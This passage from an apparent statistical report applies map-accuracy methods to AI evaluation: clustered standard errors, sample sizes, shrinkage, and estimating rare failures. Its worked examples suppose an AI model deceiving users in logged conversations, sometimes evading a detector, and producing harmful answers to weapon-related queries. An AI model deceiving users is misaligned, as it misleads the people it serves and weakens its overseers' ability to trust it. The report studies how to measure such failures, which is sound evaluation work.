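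The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model gets 90% of the easy tasks right, 75% of the medium ones and 50% of the hard ones. A simple average of the three rates puts it ahead of the first model, 72% to 65%. An average weighted by each difficulty level's share of the pool puts it behind, 86% to 88%. More data would not settle which model is better, because the two averages measure different things.

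*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) distinguishes target weights from sampling rates, which evaluators easily confuse. The target weights define what the score measures, and may come from usage logs, a policy decision or a mixture chosen for a scientific purpose. The sampling rates only determine where the evaluator collects data, and can be set to whatever gives the most precision for the money.

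Equal weights are defensible if the suite's makers have decided that every subject matters equally. If they never considered how much each subject matters, the average has no clear meaning, even if its standard error is small. Publishing each sub-score with its standard error would let readers apply weights that match their own use.

### Questions that come in clusters

The variance formula above assumes that an assessor draws units one at a time within each stratum. Map assessors sometimes draw clusters instead, such as blocks of neighbouring pixels, so that they need detailed images or field visits for fewer places. But nearby pixels tend to be right or wrong together, so ten pixels from one image carry less information than ten scattered across the map. Assessors often compromise by drawing a random sample of clusters and labelling only some of the pixels in each.

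Many AI benchmarks also have clusters, such as several questions about the same passage of text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), the usual starting point for handling them, brought clustered standard errors from the social sciences into the evaluation of language models. The method starts with the ordinary variance of the average score. For every pair of questions in the same cluster, it multiplies one question's deviation from the average score by the other's. It adds up these products, counting each pair in both orders, divides the sum by the square of the number of questions, and adds the result to the ordinary variance.

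If a model tends to do well on all the questions about one passage and badly on all those about another, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If scores within a passage are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. In the extreme case where all the questions in a cluster always get the same score, each cluster counts as a single observation.

Miller compared the two standard errors, in percentage points, using results from Anthropic's models.

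| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (school maths in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a standard error three times as large means the 9,622 DROP questions give only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. The correction hardly changes the standard error on RACE-H, but an evaluator cannot tell whether it will matter without doing the calculation.

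Repeated answers to one question also form a cluster. An evaluator who asks 200 questions five times each does not have 1,000 independent results, and should average the five answers to each question before calculating the standard error. Repetition still reduces the variance of the score. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking each question twice reduces the variance by a third, and asking four times halves it. Repetition can never remove more than two thirds of the variance, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

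### What later work has added

Several later projects follow Miller's advice. The software library *evalci* (2026) calculates confidence intervals by resampling whole clusters. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the clustered formulas, and Miller's paired comparison of two models, to any number of models. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents break European law, contains 600 requests written by varying 60 originals and reports standard errors clustered by original.

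The correction does not always change the conclusion. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, correcting for clustering widened the confidence intervals by 11% to 27%, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

Evaluators can also estimate the effect of clustering before they collect any data, with a formula from survey statistics called the design effect:

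design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of questions per cluster, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the scores within a cluster are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to safety tests, which often use many prompts generated from a few templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts give about the same precision as 290 independent ones.

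*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested such predictions on real results. One test used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of school maths problems from templates. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and measured how much a model's score varied from draw to draw. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval was almost the same width in both cases, and in the second it contained the model's score on the full pool only 51% of the time.

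A pilot study on 15 other questions gave a correlation of 0.74. With that value, the textbook formula predicted that the concentrated sample would have 2.8 times the standard deviation of the spread-out one, but the measured ratio was 3.52. Most of the gap arose because the formula leaves out the finite population correction. The spread-out sample's 100 templates used up much of a limited supply, including 30 of the 40 hardest, so its scores varied less than the formula assumes. A prediction that allowed for this came to 3.49.

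The correlation was far lower on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. Qiu found that 40 tasks from two repositories still gave only about as precise an estimate as 26 drawn at random from the full set. Choosing repositories with equal probability also made scores 3 to 4 points too low, because the plain average ignored differences in repository size. Post-stratifying by difficulty removed most of this bias and reduced the standard deviation to about 5.5 points, below the 7.1 points of an unweighted random sample.

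Clustered standard errors become unreliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites about 50 as the usual minimum. With two repositories, Qiu's cluster-based 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time, and with one repository they never did, because a single repository contains no information about how repositories differ. That information has to come from elsewhere, such as other models' published results. Multiplying the width of the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect, estimated from pilot data, restored coverage to between 93% and 98% in the concentrated samples, but coverage fell as low as 76% when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

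### How large a sample is enough?

To plan a simple random sample, an assessor guesses the accuracy p and chooses the half-width d of the 95% confidence interval. The required sample size is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Tyukavina and colleagues give the example of a map that is probably about 90% accurate. Estimating its accuracy with an interval of plus or minus 2 points requires a sample of 864 pixels. Halving the margin to 1 point requires four times as many, about 3,460. The same numbers apply to benchmark questions.

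Clustering multiplies the number of questions needed by the design effect. If the questions come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, a margin of 2 points requires about 2,900 questions instead of 864. Adding new passages, templates or repositories therefore improves precision much more than writing variants of existing questions, even if the variants are easier to write.

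Stratifying can reduce the number of tasks an evaluator needs. In the three-stratum example, a standard error of 1 point requires about 1,060 tasks in a simple random sample, but only about 710 if they are allocated among the strata by Neyman's rule. For map classes, Tyukavina and colleagues suggest at least 50 units in each stratum. With 50 units, the standard error of user's accuracy for a class is about 4 points if the accuracy is 90%, and 7 points if it is 60%.

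The guesses that planning requires can come from a pilot sample. In an example from Nepal, Tyukavina and colleagues start with 100 pixels in each of six strata. They estimate from this pilot that forest loss covers 2.9% of the country, with a standard error about a fifth as large as the estimate. They calculate from the formulas that they need 879 more pixels to reduce that to a tenth. More than half of these go to land the map shows as never forested. Only one of the 100 pilot pixels there showed forest loss, but the stratum covers 46% of the country, so even a small error rate in it greatly affects the total.

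One stratum in Nepal had no forest loss in the pilot, so the formula would have assigned it no pixels. The protocol replaces the zero with a small positive number, because 100 pixels without a loss do not prove that the stratum has none. It also treats all calculated sample sizes as guidelines, since they depend on guesses. AI evaluators should be especially careful with small tests. Bowyer and colleagues (2025), cited by Qiu, found the standard formulas unreliable for evaluations of a few hundred questions or fewer.

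### Scores for subgroups

An overall score can be precise even when the scores for individual categories are very uncertain. If an evaluator spreads 1,000 sampled tasks evenly over 50 categories, each category gets 20. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points for the whole sample but 9 for each category. Maps validated only globally have the same problem, which is why Tyukavina and colleagues warn about using them for a single region.

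The safest solution is to decide in advance which subgroups to report, make them strata and sample enough from each. The makers of one global land cover map for Europe's Copernicus programme divided the world into 149 strata and checked 21,752 sites. They added sites for rare types of land cover so that each type would have at least 100 sites on every continent.

When that is too expensive, statisticians use small area estimation, a family of methods for getting usable estimates for places or groups with little data. The standard model dates from 1979, when Robert Fay and Roger Herriot used it to estimate incomes in small places in the United States. It combines two sources of information about each subgroup. One is the direct estimate, calculated from the subgroup's own sample. The other is a prediction from a regression fitted to all the subgroups, using something known about each of them.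 For benchmark categories, that could be how often earlier models answered the questions correctly. The Fay–Herriot estimate is a weighted average of the two:

estimate = γ × direct estimate + (1 − γ) × prediction

γ = σ² / (σ² + d)

Here d is the variance of the direct estimate, and σ² measures how far the subgroups' true values typically lie from their predictions. A noisy direct estimate has a large d, which makes γ small and moves the combined estimate towards the prediction. Statisticians call this shrinkage.

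Suppose a model scores 60% in a category where the prediction is 75%. The direct estimate has a standard error of 9 points, so d is 81, and true values typically lie 6 points from their predictions, so σ² is 36. Then γ is 36/117, or 0.31, and the combined estimate is 70%. If a larger sample reduced the standard error to 2 points, γ would be 0.9 and the combined estimate would be 61.5%, close to the direct estimate.

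### What shrinkage costs

Shrinkage reduces random error but adds bias. In the example with the standard error of 9 points, giving the direct estimate a weight of 0.31 lowers its random error to about 2.8 points. If the true accuracy is 72%, near the prediction, the estimate is biased upwards by about 2 points, and the typical total error is 3.5 points instead of 9. But if the true accuracy really is 60%, the bias is more than 10 points and the total error is nearly 11, which is worse than without shrinkage. Over many categories that fit the model, the typical error falls from 9 points to 5, with estimates improving for ordinary categories but getting worse for some unusual ones.

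This is a serious drawback for safety testing, because evaluators often want to find the unusual category. If a model refuses harmful requests reliably in most languages but not in one, and that language has a small sample, shrinkage will make the language's result look more normal. Evaluators should collect more data on any category with a surprising direct estimate, whatever the smoothed estimate is.

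### Two trials of smoothing in AI evaluation

Kawano and colleagues tested a Bayesian version of the Fay–Herriot model on the two datasets described earlier, for which they knew every outcome. The first was the benchmark collection of 9,324 questions, answered by Microsoft's phi-4 model. In each of 100 repetitions, they drew 10% of the questions, about 27 per category.

They tried three kinds of extra information about the questions. The first was the answers of an earlier maths specialist model, and the second was the answers of a small general-purpose model. The third was historical difficulty, the share of about 2,200 earlier models that answered each question correctly. They first used this information in a regression, a method closely related to prediction-powered inference, to adjust each category's direct estimate if its sample had unusually easy or hard questions. The smoothing model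 then used the category averages of the same information as predictions. The table shows the typical error for a category in percentage points.

| Method | Maths specialist | General-purpose model | Historical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sample average | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Adjusted average | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Plain average, smoothed | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Adjusted average, smoothed | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
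| Adjusted average, smoothed within benchmarks | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

The method in the last row also uses the fact that the 34 categories belong to five benchmarks, and lets categories in the same benchmark influence each other more. With historical difficulty, this method reduced the error from 8.2 to 5.9 points. Plain averages needed a sample twice as large to do slightly better, at 5.6 points. Each method's 95% intervals contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time on average.

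Shrinkage alone accounted for almost none of the improvement. When Kawano and colleagues moved the plain averages towards a single common value, without extra information, the error fell only from 8.2 to 8.0 points. An evaluator with no good predictor should therefore expect little from shrinkage. Historical difficulty is available only for established benchmarks, but evaluators may most need to save money on new ones.

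The second trial used PRISM, the dataset of rated chatbot responses, this time with random samples. The researchers divided the responses into 63 groups by language model and type of conversation, and drew 10% of the ratings, about 108 per group. As extra information, they used an AI model's predictions of the ratings and facts about each response, such as its length and whether the participant had preferred it to the alternatives. The typical error on the 100-point scale was 2.5 points for plain averages, 2.1 after adjustment, and 1.5 after both adjustment and smoothing. In the quarter of groups with the least precise plain averages, the intervals shrank from 15 points wide to 7.

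Part of this gain may not carry over to other services. Knowing which responses participants preferred helps greatly in predicting their ratings, but a chatbot that shows one answer at a time doesn't record such preferences. With only the AI model's predictions, smoothing reduced the error to 2.3 points, or to 1.9 if groups that shared a language model could influence each other more. Once the other facts were included, allowing this extra influence raised the error from 1.5 points to 1.7.

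Because the best method differs between datasets, an evaluator needs a way to choose one without knowing the true values. Kawano and colleagues split the sample into five parts, fit each method to four of them and compare its estimates with the plain averages in the fifth. Those averages contain random error, which makes every method look worse than it is, so the researchers derive a correction. In the PRISM trial, the corrected procedure estimated the chosen method's error at 1.07 times its true value on average, compared with 4 times without the correction. The procedure chose about equally good methods either way, so the correction mainly helps the evaluator judge how far to trust the result.

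The errors in both trials are averages over all the groups, so they could hide a few groups whose estimates became less accurate with smoothing. Map makers similarly interpolate between checked places to predict how likely the map is to be right at any given spot. Tyukavina and colleagues allow such predictions as a supplement to the estimates from a probability sample, but not as a replacement. AI evaluators could apply the same rule by publishing each subgroup's direct estimate and sample size next to the smoothed estimate.

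## How can a rare failure be counted when most of it goes undetected?

Any map of a rare event, such as deforestation, misses some cases. These are scattered through the large area that the map shows as unchanged, where an assessor can check only a tiny fraction of the pixels, so each missed case in the sample has a very large weight. In the earlier example of a hypothetical map of 10 million pixels, three missed pixels in the sample accounted for a quarter of the estimated deforestation and nearly all of its uncertainty. Evaluators who count rare misbehaviour in large logs of AI conversations have the same difficulty.

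### Missed clearings in the Colombian Amazon

Payments to countries can depend on these few pixels. Under REDD+, a United Nations mechanism, donors pay countries for reducing deforestation, and the countries must support their claims with statistics. Olofsson, Arévalo and colleagues explain in *Mitigating the effects of omission errors on area and area change estimates* (2020) that omissions can make an estimate so uncertain that a country has no valid evidence of a reduction and therefore receives no payment. The risk is greatest where intact forest covers far more land than the clearings, which is common in countries that seek these payments.

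*Continuous monitoring of land change activities and post-disturbance dynamics* (Arévalo, Olofsson and Woodcock, 2020) mapped forest and pasture in the Colombian Amazon from 2001 to 2016 and checked 1,050 pixels, each 30 metres on a side, for each two-year period. Stable forest covered about 86% of the region's 46.8 million hectares and received 400 of the checks, so each pixel checked there represented about 100,000 hectares. For 2013 to 2015, the paper estimated that 103,000 hectares of forest had become pasture, plus or minus 30,000. Finding a single missed clearing among those 400 pixels would have roughly doubled that estimate.

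The researchers planned for a margin of error of 60% on the main type of change over the whole period. Reducing it to 25% would have required a much larger sample of almost 6,000 pixels.

Instead, they tried to predict where the omissions would be. They put all the forest within 90 metres of a mapped clearing into a separate buffer stratum and checked 50 pixels there. Tyukavina and colleagues explain that omissions tend to occur along the edges of mapped classes, where one pixel often contains several kinds of cover. On the map for the whole period, the buffer covered only 1.4% of the region, so each omission found there represented about 13,000 hectares instead of 100,000.

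The buffer reduced the standard error of the estimated area of forest turned into pasture by 54% to 98%, depending on the period. The largest reduction, for 2005 to 2007, was from 327,000 hectares to 7,000. Part of this gain comes from how the researchers calculated the standard error without a buffer. They merged the buffer's pixels into the forest stratum and treated all 450 as one random sample. But they had sampled the buffer much more densely than the rest of the forest, so merging gives its omissions too much weight and overstates the standard error that a design without a buffer would have had.

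In two of the seven periods, the standard error stayed slightly above 100,000 hectares even with the buffer. One omission in the forest outside the buffer would be enough to produce a standard error that large. Olofsson and colleagues recommend splitting large stable strata in this way, but say that further guidance will require more research.

### The same arithmetic for AI transcripts

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 transcripts of conversations with its AI model and wants to know in how many the model deceived the user. An automatic detector flags 10,000 transcripts. Reviewers read a random 500 of the flagged transcripts and a random 500 of the unflagged ones. All the numbers are invented.

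| Stratum | Transcripts | Reviewed | Cases found | Each reviewed one stands for | Estimated cases | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 500 | 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 220 |
| Unflagged | 990,000 | 500 | 1 | 1,980 | 1,980 | 1,980 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 201 | | 5,980 | 1,990 |

The stratified estimator gives 5,980 cases, or about 0.6% of all transcripts. The detector's user's accuracy is 40%, and its producer's accuracy is 4,000 / 5,980, or about 67%. But a single sampled transcript accounts for a third of the estimated cases, and the unflagged stratum contributes 99% of the estimate's variance.

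Such a result depends heavily on chance. If the detector really missed 1,980 cases, a random sample of 500 unflagged transcripts would contain none of them 37% of the time, exactly one 37% of the time, and two or more 26% of the time. If the company found none, it would estimate that there were 4,000 cases and that the detector caught them all, whereas finding two would raise the estimate to 7,960 cases, of which the detector caught half.

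The usual 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from about 2,100 to 9,900. Its lower end is too low, because the flagged transcripts alone contain about 4,000 cases. Such intervals are unreliable when a stratum yields only one or two finds. An exact binomial interval is better here. For one find in 500, it runs from 0.005% to 1.1%, or between 50 and 11,000 missed cases. The total could therefore be anywhere from about 4,000 to 15,000, and the producer's accuracy of the detector anywhere from 27% to 99%.

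The reviewers could also divide their time better. Neyman's rule would assign about 100 reviews to the flagged transcripts and 900 to the others, where most of the uncertainty lies. This would lower the standard error from 1,990 to 1,550, though the work would be tedious because the 900 would contain about two cases on average.

### What finding nothing proves

If the reviewers find no cases among the 500 unflagged transcripts, the standard formula gives that stratum an error of zero, which is wrong. Tyukavina and colleagues recommend a different type of confidence interval in this situation.

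The simplest is the rule of three. If a share p of the unflagged transcripts are cases, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Any higher rate would make an empty sample even less likely. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the solution is close to:

upper limit = 3 / n

For 500 transcripts, the limit is 0.6%, or about 5,900 missed cases among the 990,000 unflagged transcripts. So even after finding no cases in those 500, the company could not rule out that its detector misses more cases than it catches.

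For a map sample with no errors, Tyukavina and colleagues put the upper limit on the error rate at 2.3% for 100 pixels, 4.5% for 50 and 10.9% for 20. At those error rates, samples of these sizes would contain no errors 10% of the time. The rule of three uses a stricter 5% standard, which gives limits of about 3%, 6% and 14%. Evaluators who report an upper limit should state which standard they used.

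To show that the detector misses fewer than 400 cases, a tenth of the number it catches, reviewers would have to read about 7,400 unflagged transcripts without finding a case. Finding even one would raise the upper limit on missed cases by more than half. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every case they read.

### What the flagged cases can show by themselves

Reviewing only flagged transcripts takes much less work. It can prove that a failure happens and show what it looks like, which may be all engineers need to start fixing it. If reviewers choose the flagged transcripts at random, they can also estimate the detector's user's accuracy, here 40%, and a minimum for the total number of failures. The flagged stratum contains about 4,000 cases, plus or minus 430, so the whole log very probably contains at least 3,500.

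Reading more flagged transcripts cannot reveal the total number of failures, because the unflagged transcripts had no chance of being selected. The producer's accuracy of the detector, meaning the share of all failures that it flags, is also unknown, because calculating it requires a count of the missed cases. A company that reads all 10,000 flagged transcripts removes the sampling error from the estimate of 4,000, but it still doesn't know how many failures are in the other 990,000.

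Trends in flagged cases are also hard to interpret. If an improved detector caught 80% of the cases instead of 67%, the number of confirmed cases would rise from 4,000 to almost 4,800 with no change in the model's behaviour. Comparisons between two models are hard to interpret for the same reason, since the model with fewer confirmed cases may fail in ways that the detector misses.

A random sample can make an estimate less dependent on how much a detector misses. *Europe's land take and the loss of nature and cropland* (Venter, Czúcz and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much land became built-up between 2018 and 2023. Its algorithm marked a pixel as newly built if the pixel's probability of being built-up was rising faster than a set threshold. As the researchers raised the threshold, the area marked on the map steadily shrank, but the area estimated from their random sample of 9,893 sites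 hardly changed.

### A buffer of middling scores

Venter and colleagues also used a buffer, but defined it by each pixel's trend rather than by its nearness to mapped change. They set the threshold for newly built land at a trend of 0.05 and put pixels with trends between 0.03 and 0.05 in the buffer, because inspecting the map suggested that most omissions fell in that range. The conference abstract *Improved area estimation technique based on the stratification of forest* proposes a similar buffer for deforestation, based on the estimated probability of change, because rings around mapped clearings have not always worked.

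This version could also work for transcripts, which have detector scores but no locations. Suppose 50,000 of the unflagged transcripts have middling scores and the company makes them a separate stratum, leaving 940,000 with low scores. The table compares three ways of dividing the same 1,000 reviews, assuming the detector misses 1,980 cases.

| Reviews of flagged / middling / low-scoring transcripts | Standard error if all missed cases have middling scores | Standard error if missed cases are spread evenly | Upper limit on missed cases outside the buffer, after no finds there |
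|---|---|---|---|
| 500 / no buffer / 500 | 1,990 | 1,990 | 5,900 (all unflagged) |
| 500 / 250 / 250 | 660 | 2,670 | 11,200 |
| 250 / 250 / 500 | 690 | 1,910 | 5,600 |

In the second row, the company makes room for the buffer's reviews by reviewing fewer of the other unflagged transcripts. If all the missed cases have middling scores, the reviewers will find about ten of them, each representing 200 transcripts, and the standard error falls by two thirds. But only 250 reviews are left for the 940,000 low-scoring transcripts, so the upper limit on missed cases there rises to 11,200. If the missed cases are spread evenly, the standard error rises too, because each case found outside the buffer represents 3,760 transcripts.

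Taking the buffer's reviews from the flagged stratum is much better because that stratum contributes so little to the total uncertainty. It gives almost the full gain if the guess about the buffer is right and does no harm if the guess is wrong.

A badly chosen buffer widens the confidence interval but does not bias the estimate. Venter and colleagues make this point about their own buffer, whose range they could not prove was the best.

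Still, a buffer of transcripts with middling scores is less likely to contain the missed cases than a ring of forest around mapped clearings. Missed clearings are likely to be in that ring because new clearings often extend old ones and mixed pixels occur at edges. A transcript gets a middling score when the detector picks up some signs of the problem, but a kind of deception that its developers never anticipated might score close to zero. An evaluator could also try buffers that don't depend on the score, such as other conversations by the same user or on the same task as a flagged one. With any of these buffers, the low-scoring transcripts still need a random sample of their own.

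### Daily measurement at Pinterest

The image-sharing platform Pinterest has used methods like these every day for over a year to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. It estimates prevalence, the share of a day's views that went to violating content. A violating image that 10,000 people saw therefore counts 10,000 times as much as one that a single person saw.

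Pinterest already has models that give each item a risk score. The system makes each item's chance of selection proportional to its views multiplied by its score, instead of dividing items into a few strata. With equal views, an item that scores 0.8 is eight times as likely to be sampled as one that scores 0.1, and the weights correct for this. The system adds a small constant to every score so that no item has a zero chance, and gives a typical score to items without one. A language model then labels the sampled items, and people check a random subset of its labels.

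Using the risk scores raised the share of violating items in the sample by 6 to 11.4 times in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence. It does not publish the prevalence itself.

Relying too heavily on the scores brings back the problem of the Colombian forest. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violations, and drew samples of 10,000. Using the scores narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Squaring them first narrowed it by roughly another 15%, but made some weights so large that the effective sample size was less than a tenth of the actual size. Raising the scores to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using them unchanged. With such extreme selection, the sample rarely includes violations that the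 risk model scored low, and each one it does include has an enormous weight.

Making the simulated risk scores much less accurate widened the interval by 63%, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value. A company could therefore replace its detector without creating a false trend in its estimates, as long as it kept the known selection chances and the weights.

Prevalence correlated only weakly with the number of user-reported violations that Pinterest had confirmed. Some people don't report content they were looking for, and reports of rare violations are too few to track. Counting reports would therefore have been a poor substitute for the sample.

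A few heavily weighted items can still dominate a day's estimate. When the estimate jumps, Pinterest relabels the same items and has experts check the most influential violations before it accepts the change. Labelling mistakes matter more as violations become rarer. At a prevalence of 0.1%, if a labeller wrongly marks one innocent item in a thousand, about half of the items it marks as violations are innocent. The single unflagged case in the transcript example deserves a second reading for the same reason.

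An AI company could apply the same design to its conversation logs, but some of the model's failures would be harder to label. Experts can usually label an image by looking at it and applying a written rule, but someone reading a transcript may be unable to tell whether the model's answer was an honest mistake or a deception.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Before a model is released, there is no log to sample, and a test of a thousand queries may contain no failures. In that case, the rule of three still allows a failure rate of up to 0.3%, which could mean 3,000 failures in a million queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues try to get more information from such a test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

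Their method uses the fact that a model's answers to the same query vary. A query that the model almost always refuses may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. The researchers call this chance the query's elicitation probability. It measures how close each query came to causing a failure, even if no failure occurred. Tiny chances add up over many queries. A million queries with a one-in-a-million chance each would produce at least one failure 63% of the time.

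The riskiest queries matter most, and a larger set of queries will contain riskier ones. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a shorter record, predicts how the highest risk grows with the size of the set. The researchers convert each query's probability p to a score, −log(−log p). They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such queries are, fit a straight line, and extend it to rarer queries.

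In an invented example, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of queries grows tenfold. If the scores follow a straight line, it keeps shrinking by a third with each further tenfold increase, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%.

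Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had an AI model write 100,000 queries per substance and calculated, for four of Anthropic's models, the probability of particular harmful outputs. They then used a small set of queries to forecast the highest probability in a larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

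Across all the sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been far off. For safety decisions, the method has a considerable advantage over a simpler one, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

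A forecast within a factor of ten can help a company decide whether a failure is likely to occur at all after release, but it is too rough to replace counting. It is also a form of model-based inference, because it assumes that the line stays straight over the next hundred thousand queries, which the first thousand cannot guarantee.

The method also assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiment because the researchers drew both sets from the same pool. Real users will ask things the test prompts don't cover, and attackers will adapt their requests after each refusal. Jones and colleagues suggest that data from a limited trial release could reduce this mismatch, although it would not capture later changes in what people ask.

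## What happens to a score when the answer key is wrong?

The calculations so far assume that whoever labels a sampled pixel or marks a sampled answer gets it right. But interpreters misread images, and benchmark makers put wrong answers in their keys. The usual analysis counts every disagreement as an error by the map or the model, so errors in the reference labels distort the score. They usually lower it, but they raise it if the model makes the same mistakes as the key.

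Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with two possible answers each. A model answers 90% of them correctly, and the key is right on 95%. If the model's mistakes are independent of the key's, both are right on 85.5% of the questions (0.90 × 0.95) and both are wrong on 0.5% (0.10 × 0.05). When both are wrong, their answers match because there is only one wrong answer to each question, so the model gets credit for that 0.5% too and scores 86%.

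Now suppose the model repeats every mistake in the key. The 50 questions with a wrong key are then among the 100 that the model gets wrong, but it gets credit for all 50, so its apparent accuracy is 95%. At the other extreme, the model answers all 50 correctly and loses credit for each, so its apparent accuracy is 85%. We can't tell from the score alone which case applies.

For independent errors, if a is the model's accuracy and k is the key's, the formula is:

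apparent accuracy = ak + (1 − a)(1 − k)

When questions have many possible answers, two independent mistakes rarely match, so the second term is close to zero. A perfect model scores only k on either kind of test.

*Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (Foody, 2024) explains when to expect each kind of error. Independent errors can arise when the reference labels are made differently from the map, such as by people visiting the places. Shared errors are likely when the map and the reference labels both come from satellite or aerial images, because images that confuse the algorithm may also confuse the person labeling them. In AI testing, a question writer and a model could share an error if both learned from the same mistaken textbook.

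### Effects on rare classes

The error matrix for cleared forest near the start of this report assumed perfect reference labels. Foody used the same proportions in a 2010 example, which Tyukavina and colleagues cite, and asked what an assessor would see if the reference labels were only 95% accurate. With independent errors, the 1,000 pixels would look like this:

| | Reference: cleared | Reference: not cleared | Total |
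|---|---|---|---|
| **Map: cleared** | 175 | 85 | 260 |
| **Map: not cleared** | 55 | 685 | 740 |
| **Total** | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

The reference labels miss 10 of the 200 real clearings and mark 40 of the 800 other pixels as cleared, so clearing appears to cover 23.0% of the land instead of 20%. They agree with the map on 171 of the 180 clearings it got right and on 4 of its 80 false ones. Producer's accuracy therefore appears to be 175 / 230, or 76.1%, when it is really 90%. User's accuracy falls only from 69.2% to 67.3%. The map seems to miss 55 clearings, but at 36 of those pixels the map is right and the reference is wrong.

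As in the Pinterest example, errors in the reference labels distort results far more when the class is rare. In an extreme case from Foody (2013), a class covers 0.5% of the map and the reference labels are 80% accurate. Out of 1,000 pixels, 5 belong to the class, and the reference correctly labels 4 of them. It also wrongly assigns 199 of the other 995 to the class. The class therefore appears to cover 20.3% of the map, over 40 times its true extent.

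The map in this example is 70% accurate, and its producer's accuracy would appear to be 31% instead of 70%. But its user's accuracy would appear to rise from 1.2% to 20.7%, because the map and the reference both contain so many false positives that these often coincide by chance.

### Why a larger sample does not help

As with a biased sample, checking more items reduces only the random error. Tyukavina and colleagues advise assessors to improve the labels rather than add more of the same quality once the bias from reference errors exceeds the confidence interval. In the example of the 90% accurate model that appears to be 86% accurate, the bias is 4 points, and about 290 questions are enough to make the 95% confidence interval narrower than plus or minus 4 points.

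In a 2020 study, Radoux and Bogaert found that 100 sites labelled with 99% accuracy gave a better estimate of a map's overall accuracy than 10,000 sites labelled with 95% accuracy. The formula above shows how this can happen. The table gives errors in percentage points, assuming independent mistakes. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error.

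| Map's true accuracy | Sites | Accuracy of labels | Bias | Standard error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 99% | 0.8 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 95% | 4.0 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| 80% | 100 | 99% | 0.6 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 80% | 10,000 | 95% | 3.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |

The small sample is better for the first map but worse for the second, so the finding doesn't always hold. With 300 carefully labelled sites, the total error would be 2.0 points for the first map and 2.4 for the second, both lower than with the 10,000 sites. Benchmark makers face the same trade-off when they decide whether to write more questions or check the ones they have.

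### How often experts disagree

Map makers have tested their reference labels by having several people interpret the same images. Tyukavina and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Powell and colleagues in which experts disagreed on about 30% of cases. In 2020, Pengra and colleagues found 88% agreement overall, ranging from 94% for water to 46% for disturbed land. *How response designs and class proportions affect the accuracy of validation data* (Radoux, Waldner and Bogaert, 2019) reports a typical accuracy of 80% for image interpretation, with individual interpreters ranging from 11% to 100%.

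If two interpreters are equally good and make independent mistakes, 88% agreement implies that each is right about 94% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, they could agree just as often but be much less accurate.

Many disagreements between labellers come from mixed land cover rather than carelessness. If a pixel is 51% grass and 49% crops, two competent people can easily differ on which covers more. One solution is to label a set of points inside the pixel and count them, but a fixed number of points will be more than obvious pixels need and too few for close calls. Radoux and colleagues suggest adding points until the majority is clear. In simulations on a detailed map of southern Belgium, this reduced labelling work by 50% to 75%. Benchmark makers could similarly start with two reviewers per question and add more only where those two disagree.

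Elmes, Alemohammad and colleagues (2020) find in *Accounting for Training Data Error in Machine Learning Applied to Earth Observations* that map makers rarely examine the error in their reference data or adjust their reported accuracy for it, even though published methods exist for doing so.

### What audits of AI benchmarks found

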